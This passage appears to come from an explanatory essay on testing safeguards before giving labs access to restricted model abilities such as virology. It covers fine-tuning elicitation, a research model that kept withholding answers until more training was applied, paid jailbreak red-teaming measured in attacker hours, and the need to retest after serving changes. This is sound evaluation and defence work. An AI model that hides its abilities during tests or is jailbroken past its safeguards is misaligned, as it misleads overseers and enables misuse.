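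Failing to recover an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model that kept withholding answers despite prompting and light fine-tuning but revealed them after more training.

A hosted model has to contain virology for the laboratory to use it, so recovering virology by fine-tuning shows that the grant depends on keeping the weights and any fine-tuning service away from people without the grant, not that the grant failed. The same result would be a failure for a model whose developer claimed to have removed virology, or planned to publish the weights on that basis.

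### How strong a claim the tests support

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three arguments that a model won't do something: it lacks the ability, its safeguards prevent it, or it could but reliably chooses not to. Fine-tuning a model to elicit the ability tests the first argument. A grant relies on the second, which testers have to support by attacking the safeguards.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what such an argument might look like. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid attackers try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each attacker completes and how many hours they spend. The developer can then compare the time needed to get harmful requests answered with how much the model would help somebody trying to cause harm.

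The developer would test account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The main group of testers keep their accounts but are told each time they would have been banned. A second group measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer adds that time to a tester's hours for each ban. If a tester needs 10 hours of attacks and would have been banned three times, and a new account takes 5 hours, the total is 25 hours.

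Safeguards that take a long time to break are a more realistic goal than safeguards that never fail. Computer Weekly reported that the AI Security Institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

Clymer and colleagues' argument requires that the requests are representative, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. The attackers in their test only have to be better than novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Good results would therefore support a claim about a lone amateur, but wouldn't show what a well-funded group could do.

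Test results also go out of date as attackers learn. Clymer and colleagues want test attacks to continue after release, so that the developer has enough warning (one month, in their example) to fix the safeguards or restrict access before the risk crosses its limit. Changes to the provider's software also require new tests, even if the model stays the same. Huang and Singh recommend repeating the cache and mixed-batch tests after every change to the serving system, since a faster way of grouping requests could break the separation between customers.
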